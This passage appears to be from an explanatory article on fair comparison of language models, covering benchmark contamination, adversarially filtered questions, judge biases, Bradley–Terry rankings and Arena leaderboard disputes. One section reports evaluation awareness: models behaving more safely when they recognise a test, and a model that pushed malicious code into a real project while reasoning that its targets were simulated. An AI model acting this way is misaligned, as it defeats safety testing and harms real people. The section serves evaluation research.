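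The researchers also found a way to distinguish the effect of practice from that of memorised questions. On the tests ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, which doesn't ask the model to pick a lettered option. The advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Memorised questions are an unlikely explanation for a lead that depends on the format. Testers comparing two models can run the same check by changing the answer format and measuring the gap again.

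The remedy is to train both models on the same task data before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and compared the resulting rankings with those of the original models.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

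The extra training could have made the rankings agree artificially, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models before that training by how well they predicted texts from 2025, which none of them could have seen. Among models without instruction training (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests), this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78, which makes an artificial agreement less likely. For instruction-trained models, the average was only 0.51. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ greatly are easy to rank consistently, so the result is weaker evidence about two models of similar size.

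The main objection is that the method compares what the models could become, while most customers use them as released. If A scores 70% and B scores 60% as released, but B leads by 75% to 72% after equal training, A is the better choice for someone who won't train either. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend equal training alongside ordinary testing, especially for people choosing a model to adapt. Practice also isn't always an unfair advantage. Practice in reading contracts probably makes a model more useful to a law firm, but practice only in choosing a letter from A to D does not, so a firm could test both models on its own contracts, in the way it plans to use them.

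Equal training is also hard to arrange, because some companies don't let customers train their models and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. Scores also depend on which training data is used. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 differed by over 16 points depending on the dataset, which is more than most gaps that testers want to measure.

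Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no separate training set. They first train the model by trial and error on a single question with a known answer. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for giving its most frequent answer to each question. To check that this did not just fit the models to the test, they trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost equal.

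When the researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its specialised descendants, the descendants' average lead of 27 points nearly disappeared. They conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, the 27 points come from scores in the models' original papers, so part of the change may reflect different test setups. Rewarding the most common answer also makes a model more consistent, which is itself valuable to users. One descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage, so the method does not erase every difference between models.

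### Questions that a model helped to choose or write

Test makers often want harder questions, and one way to get them is to discard those an existing model can answer. This puts that model at a disadvantage, even against an equally good one.

To simulate the effect, suppose A and B each have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 1,000 questions, so both average 50%. Testers run A once and keep only the questions it gets wrong, about 500. The table shows what the models would score on the questions they kept, averaged over many simulated tests.

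| Correlation between the models' chances of success | A, original answers | A, new answers | B | B's lead over A's new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 8 points |
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 50% | 17 points |

If a test keeps only the questions model A got wrong, A scores zero when the testers count its original answers. If A answers again, it gets some questions right that it had missed by bad luck. The filter then lowers both models' scores equally if they find exactly the same questions hard. Otherwise, it removes more of the questions A is good at than of those B is good at. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error on 500 questions is about 2.9 points, and B's false lead of 8 points would be statistically significant in about five tests out of six.

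*Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 test of expert-level questions, excluded proposed questions that leading models of the time could answer. Those models' low scores therefore partly reflect this filtering, and so does a newer model's lead over them. A comparison between two newer models is fairer, although the filtering may still lower the score of whichever more closely resembles the models used to filter the questions.

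Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier case of this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four tests with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed any question that most of the classifiers got right. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. On MNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

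Each model also scored much worse on tests filtered with that model, and the ranking of the other models changed with which model was used as the filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of these ranking changes are due to chance, since small differences can reorder models that all score close to guessing. They also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. Scores on a hard test made this way may therefore depend heavily on questions whose answer key is doubtful.

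Selecting tasks by one model's failures can also favour that model. Suppose A and B each solve 350 of 500 tasks, and reviewers check only the 150 that A failed. They find 80 with faulty grading and delete them. A's score rises to 350 out of 420, or 83%. If B had solved 20 of the deleted tasks, its score is 330 out of 420, or 79%. OpenAI's audit also checked only tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks it found are 16% of the full test, so this selection doesn't weaken the case against the benchmark. But anyone who rescored models after removing just those tasks would favour o3. Reviewers who want to repair a test for a comparison should check a random sample of tasks, or every task that either model failed.

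When a model writes the questions, its mistakes can end up in the answer key. Suppose A writes 1,000 questions and records wrong answers to 50 of them because it learned something false. When A takes the test, it repeats those mistakes and gets credit for all 50, while B answers them correctly and gets none. If both models score 80% on the other 950 questions, A ends up with 81% and B with 76%. Models can also supply only part of a test. For HellaSwag, text-generating models wrote the wrong options and other models filtered them, as Phang and colleagues describe.

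Testers can check for this bias by having experts mark the two models' answers to the questions on which they disagree, without telling them which model gave which answer. They can also have B write or filter a second test in the same way as the first. If each model wins on the test it wrote or filtered, neither result is good evidence of a general lead. It is simpler to have humans, or a third model unrelated to either, write the questions, and to choose them without looking at either model's results.

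### When one model recognises the test

A further problem with safety tests is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose two models, A and B, both misbehave in 2% of cases when they recognise a test and in 10% when they don't. If A recognises a test 90% of the time, it misbehaves in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% of cases. If B recognises one 40% of the time, its rate is 6.8%. A seems more than twice as safe, but both would misbehave in 10% of cases in ordinary use if neither mistook it for a test.

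Models differ in how often they suspect that they are being tested. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Newer models are not always more suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

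Counting such remarks does not reliably measure recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Yet Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If testers compared only the runs in which neither model mentioned a test, they would probably still include many in which one or both had recognised it.

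A better test is to change the cues and see whether the gap changes. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the answer lowered the average to 13.2%, and adding a statement that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The largest drop for a single model under either statement was 44.3 percentage points. Adding the same sentence to every model's prompt could therefore change how the models rank on safety.

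The experiment does not establish that recognition caused these changes. Compliance fell both when the prompt pointed to a test and when it pointed to a real situation, so the models may have become more careful after any reminder of consequences. Only 21 of the 140 differences that Nayan and colleagues examined were statistically significant, and that number fell to one with a simpler grader that looked for keywords.

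Other researchers have changed whether a model is aware of being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research reported in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. This suggests that recognising a test usually makes a model look safer than it is.

Reasoning that a scenario is simulated can also accompany worse behaviour. In a July 2026 security test by AISI, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm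 real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scenario as a simulation. Discarding those runs would favour whichever model most often justified its behaviour this way.

The incident also led to a dispute about newer models, which behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Lower attack rates alone can't settle this, because either cause would produce them.

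More realistic tests may reduce the problem. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, based on Anthropic's Petri software. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in the simulation than in Petri. AISI also ran summaries of its staff's real tasks through the simulation. If a model still suspects a test when the task is real, the software around the task is probably causing the suspicion. Reducing suspicion helps a comparison most when testers check how often each model suspects a test, since a scenario that convinces only one of them could make the comparison less fair.

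### New, dated and secret questions

If testers suspect that one model has seen the public questions, they can use questions that neither model could have seen. They can do this in several ways, but each leaves some other bias in place.

| Remedy | What can still favour one model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written questions | Practice at the type of task, signs of a test | Experts have to write and check them |
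| Questions dated after both models' training | Practice, old problems that reappear in new texts | Few questions, which soon become old |
| Secret questions that testers keep on their own computers | Practice, signs of a test | Outsiders can't check the questions |

Fresh tests are usually small because writing new questions takes a lot of work, but they can still be as accurate as a larger public test that favours one model. Suppose a public test of 1,000 questions overstates A's lead by three points and has a paired standard error of 0.94 points. Its typical total error is √(3² + 0.94²), or about 3.1 points. A fresh test with 100 questions and no bias has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so it is slightly more accurate. Adding fresh questions would reduce its error further, but adding public questions with the same bias could not bring the public test's error below three points.

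OpenAI favours tests whose tasks experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. For programming, it recommends SWE-bench Pro in the meantime. Using the same method of questioning, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. A small lead on SWE-bench Pro could still come from unequal exposure to its tasks.

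Dated questions are easier to produce because testers can collect them from material that people publish anyway. Zhang and colleagues gathered more than 50,000 documents from 2025 for their check on text prediction. Questions with verified answers are much scarcer, and the 99 recent LeetCode problems in the study described earlier were too few to separate most neighbouring models. A question from this month is new to today's models but may be in the training data of next year's, so a leaderboard that keeps its old questions will gradually favour newer entries. If testers replace the questions, they have to rerun the older models to keep the comparison paired.

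Secret questions can stay useful longer if the models' developers never receive them. When testers use a model through a company's service, they send the company every question. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions or train on them, but testers usually can't verify that it complies. It is safer for the developer to hand over the model and let someone else run the test.

NIST is building a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. Under the road map NIST (2026) published on July 24, data providers supply datasets that nobody else can access, and developers volunteer their models for testing on them. All models are tested on the same data and scored with the same metrics, and NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category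 for sensitive material.

The programme launched with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and with results from only one model, so it couldn't yet compare two. NIST planned to accept very few further tests and models in the first phase. It also cautions that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. Participation is voluntary, so someone choosing between two models may find that only one has taken part.

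Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could read the tasks, the tests and the original solutions, which let them discover that hidden tests rejected correct fixes. Competitors with an interest in finding mistakes can't inspect a sequestered test this way, and a fault that hurts only one model could remain for years. The organisers can reduce this risk by letting independent reviewers inspect a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing questions they no longer use.

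## Comparing two answers to the same prompt side by side

A request for advice or a cover letter has no answer key, so testers often compare two models' answers side by side. They give both models the same prompt and ask a person or another language model which answer is better. Neither model gets an easier prompt, but the result still depends on the judge, on how well the prompt suits each model, and on random variation in each model's answers.

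Judges are often more consistent when they compare answers than when they grade them one at a time. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judge models assessed six candidate answers for each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two answers was better 75% of the time when they scored each answer separately, and 88% of the time when they compared the answers directly, in both orders. Two judges can agree because they share a bias, but direct comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings slightly more often than separate scores did (73% of the time, compared with 63% to 69%).

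### Biases that come from the judge

A judge may favour whichever answer comes first. If it picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time and model A always comes first, A will seem to win by 60 to 40. Random ordering removes this bias on average. Testers can also show every pair in both orders and count a tie when the judge picks a different answer each time.

People have this bias too. The company Arena runs a public leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, based on users' votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 it found a bias towards the answer on the left in votes from one part of its site. Arena corrected for the bias in its calculations but didn't publish how large it was.

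Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, measured how much presentation can sway a judge model. They took 500 pairs of answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions and added repeated text to the end of one answer in each pair. The judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 29% of the time when A had the repetition and 81% of the time when B had it. The effect nearly disappeared when only one of the two answers was correct.

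The same figures allow an estimate of the order bias. The answer without repetition won 81% of the time as answer A but only 71% as answer B, and o3 chose A in 65% of the unaltered pairs. If A was always the answer shown first and the models were in random order, o3 favoured the first answer by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the experiment wasn't designed to measure order bias.

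Long answers with headings and bold text may also win votes without being better. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. It estimates how much each feature sways the votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. When Remeli and Hardt made the same adjustment on questions with known answers, their rankings barely changed.

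Such an adjustment can also remove real merit. A model's answers may be longer because they are more complete. Remeli and Hardt found that answers with repetition also tended to be wrong more often, so a judge that penalizes repetition is relying partly on a useful sign of error.

Judge models may also prefer their own answers, or those of related models. Adjusting for this made little difference to Remeli and Hardt's rankings of 10 to 27 models, but that is weak evidence that the bias is harmless when comparing only two models, one of them related to the judge. Any favouritism would then help the same model in every comparison, and no calculation could separate it from that model's ability. Testers need a judge unrelated to either model, or human votes to check the judge against.

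Evaluators usually hide the models' names from human judges until after the vote. Users sometimes get around this by asking a model to identify itself. Arena discards those conversations, which account for less than 4% of its votes.

### From votes to a ranking

The simplest summary is the win rate. A tie usually counts as half a win, so a model with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 60%. Ignoring ties can change the ranking of the models, as in the earlier example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues.

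Win rates can also mislead when models face different opponents. Suppose A and C never meet.

| Contest | Number of contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | A wins 60, B wins 40 |
| B against C | 300 | B wins 225, C wins 75 |

B wins 265 of its 400 contests, or 66%, and A wins only 60%. But A beat B, and B's record looks better only because it mostly played the weak model C. The Bradley–Terry formula corrects for this by giving each model a strength, π:

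chance that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to 1. B's strength is then 3, because 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, and A's is 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) = 60%. A now ranks first, and the formula predicts that it would beat C in 4.5/5.5, or 82%, of contests. With more models the results rarely fit exactly, so software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

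Leaderboards usually convert strengths to points, with 400 points for each tenfold ratio between two models' strengths. A is 70 points above B, and B is 191 above C. On this scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51% of contests, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

The adjustment for style uses the same formula in another form. If θ is the natural logarithm of a model's strength,

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ + w × difference in length))

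The software estimates w from the votes along with the strengths. Position, formatting and a shared developer can each have a similar term.

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, which make up over a third of Chatbot Arena's data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older extension in which the chance that model i beats model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ), and a larger ν means more ties. With ν = 2, two equal models each win a third of their contests and tie the rest. This extension predicted ties with errors of over 10%, so Ameli and colleagues let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair, which fitted the data much better.

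A single ranking can also hide disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models and two groups of voters. In one group, 40% of voters consider model f the best and 60% consider it the worst. In the other, every voter puts f fourth. Both groups produce the same results for every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry formula ranks f last in both. Someone who shares the taste of the 40% would choose badly by following that ranking.

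### Who shares a prompt with whom

In a public arena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes. Two models answer the same prompt only when they are paired, so their ratings come mostly from different prompts, voters and opponents. A fixed list of prompts avoids this. Evaluators can compare every pair of models on every prompt, or compare each model's answers with those of one reference model.

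| Design | What models A and B share | Judgements for 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair on a fixed list of 500 prompts | All prompts | 95,000 |
| One reference model on the same list | All prompts and the opponent's answers | 10,000 |
| Public arena | Only the prompts of their own contests | As many as users provide |

Comparing each model with a reference model saves most of the work, but the results may not show which of the two is better. Suppose a judge ranks the answers of models A and B and the reference R to three prompts.

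| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | B | A | R |
| Prompt 2 | A | R | B |
| Prompt 3 | R | B | A |

A beats R on two prompts and B beats R on only one, yet B beats A on two. Comparing every pair of models reveals this cycle, but no ranking can represent it, because each model beats one rival and loses to the other. The Bradley–Terry formula would give all three the same strength.

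The prompts in a public arena also change over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also simulated 2,000 contests among four models while the kind of task gradually changed. When one model left halfway through, the final ranking of the four was different from when it stayed, because its record covered mainly the earlier tasks.

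As with test scores, separate error bars for two models can mislead readers about the difference between them. Arena gives each model a range of possible ranks based on which error bars overlap. Suppose A has 1,500 points and B has 1,490, each with an error bar of ±6. The bars overlap, but the interval for A's lead depends on how the errors in the two ratings are correlated.

| Correlation of the errors | 95% interval for A's lead |
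|---|---|
| +0.5 | +4.0 to +16.0 |
| 0 | +1.5 to +18.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 to +20.4 |

The correlation between A's and B's estimated ratings tends to be positive when both models mostly faced the same few opponents, because an error in those opponents' ratings moves both models' ratings the same way. Contests between A and B lower the correlation, because a lucky win for one is a loss for the other. If the two models' error bars don't overlap, the lead is significant whatever the correlation. If they do overlap, readers need the covariance or the original votes to tell whether the lead is significant.

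### Do judged pairs find the more accurate model?

Remeli and Hardt (ICML 2026) tested this on questions with known answers. They used MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions. A judge model compared two answers at a time, without the answer key, and chose the one it rated more likely to be correct. They turned these choices into a Bradley–Terry ranking and compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

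With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two rankings agreed on 91% to 94% of model pairs on four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, only four of 45 pairs were in the wrong order. Agreement was 80% on the fifth, SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When it marked each SimpleQA answer as right or wrong instead of comparing two answers, agreement fell to about 62%. Apparently, a judge that doesn't know the answer can still pick the more plausible of two answers.

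In their conference slides, Remeli and Hardt report that the rank correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, is above 0.79. The averages across benchmarks for the three main judges fit that figure, at 0.80 to 0.82, but tau was 0.6 on SimpleQA with gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

Side-by-side judging wasn't always better. With o3 as the judge, scoring answers separately gave an average tau of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for judging them in pairs. A tester whose judge knows the subject well may therefore gain nothing from comparing answers in pairs.

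In about 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the vote. Rankings based on these pairs alone still had a tau of 0.68, partly because the judge tended to vote against repetition and weaker models produced more of it.

This is good evidence that judged pairs of answers can rank a varied group of models by accuracy. It is weaker evidence that they can separate two models of similar accuracy, because the researchers removed models within one percentage point of each other, although they report that this had little effect on the correlations. They also didn't test models trained to score well with the judge. A ranking by pairs can't show whether the best model is good, only that it beat the others. The study also doesn't establish whether judged pairs work as well for requests without a right answer, where testers need them most.

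### Unequal conditions in a public arena

Singh and colleagues examined two million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They argue that the site gave a few large companies advantages over others. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

One advantage was private testing, which let companies enter unnamed variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues identified 27 variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. They did this mainly by asking the unnamed models who had made them, so the counts are approximate.

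Choosing the best of many variants raises the score even if the variants are equally good, because luck makes the highest score too high. The same happens when choosing the best of several prompts. Arena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the gain fades as new votes arrive.

If the variants differ, the company can also pick one that voters really do prefer. Singh and colleagues simulated this and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena fairly objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Still, fresh votes would not remove this second kind of gain. Arena sees it as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but it makes comparisons unequal if one company tries 27 variants and another tries one.

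Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the error bars overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. This is correct, since the gap was only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company still benefits from that noise if it can publish the higher score.

Arena says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that any company may use it. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He was disappointed that Arena's first reply in the wider dispute did not address the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and hide all but the best score. When a company does this, its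 published score can be accurate and still not show how many models the company tested.

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Companies whose models appear in more contests receive more user prompts, and OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

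Arena and Singh and colleagues report similar shares for open models when the count includes models whose weights anyone can download. Arena gives 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%. The figure Arena disputes, 8.8%, is close to Singh and colleagues' figure for fully open-source models alone.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data to see whether the data help. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed list of 500 prompts from Arena, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference model and GPT-4o as the judge.

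| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score didn't improve. Arena correctly replies that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. It does show that training on these prompts can greatly improve results on similar ones without making a model better in general.

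Arena has since changed several practices. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to contests between models that appear often, which also widened its error bars. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. It also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had been quietly dropped, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. Reweighting still can't show how a retired model would do on this month's prompts.

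Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. Arena also still gives them conversation data from these tests. It promises that at least 20% of contests will be between public models only, and that public models will typically have equal chances of appearing. But it has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish the score of every variant tested.

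### Correcting many model votes with a few human ones

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so testers often use a judge model instead. Arena launched AutoEvals in July 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals rank models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. A reward model is trained to predict which answer people will prefer. If a judge model's choices differ systematically from people's, collecting more of its votes makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the error.

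A small set of human votes can correct this. Suppose a judge model compares A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers A on 62% of them. On another 500 prompts, chosen at random from the same source, both the judge and people vote. The judge prefers A on 63% of these and people prefer A on 57%, so the judge seems to favour A by six points. The corrected estimate is

62% − (63% − 57%) = 56%

The judge's votes alone would give a 95% interval of 61% to 63%, which does not contain this estimate. The corrected estimate's interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty in the correction. How much the judge's votes help depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual prompts.

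| Method | Standard error | Human votes needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human votes alone | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Corrected, disagreement on 20% of prompts | 2.0 points | About 590 |
| Corrected, disagreement on 10% of prompts | 1.5 points | About 1,130 |

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues extend this method to many models in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*. They add a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of an unreliable judge, and give each model a range of possible ranks. To decide whether two models can share a rank, they use the covariance between the models' estimated win rates instead of checking whether separate error bars overlap.

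"Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models" estimates a range of possible ranks for each model and tests the method on 14,947 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 12 models, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Ranges based only on a judge model's votes often conflicted with the human ranking. Ranges corrected with a small set of human votes were more likely to include the human ranking.

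*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single pair of models, with a cheap judge on every prompt and trusted labels on a small share of them. In both cases, the prompts with human votes must be representative of the rest. If people vote only on short, easy prompts, the correction may be wrong for long and difficult ones. A new model may also write in a style that the judge rates higher than people do, so testers need some fresh human votes on its answers before they rely on an old correction.
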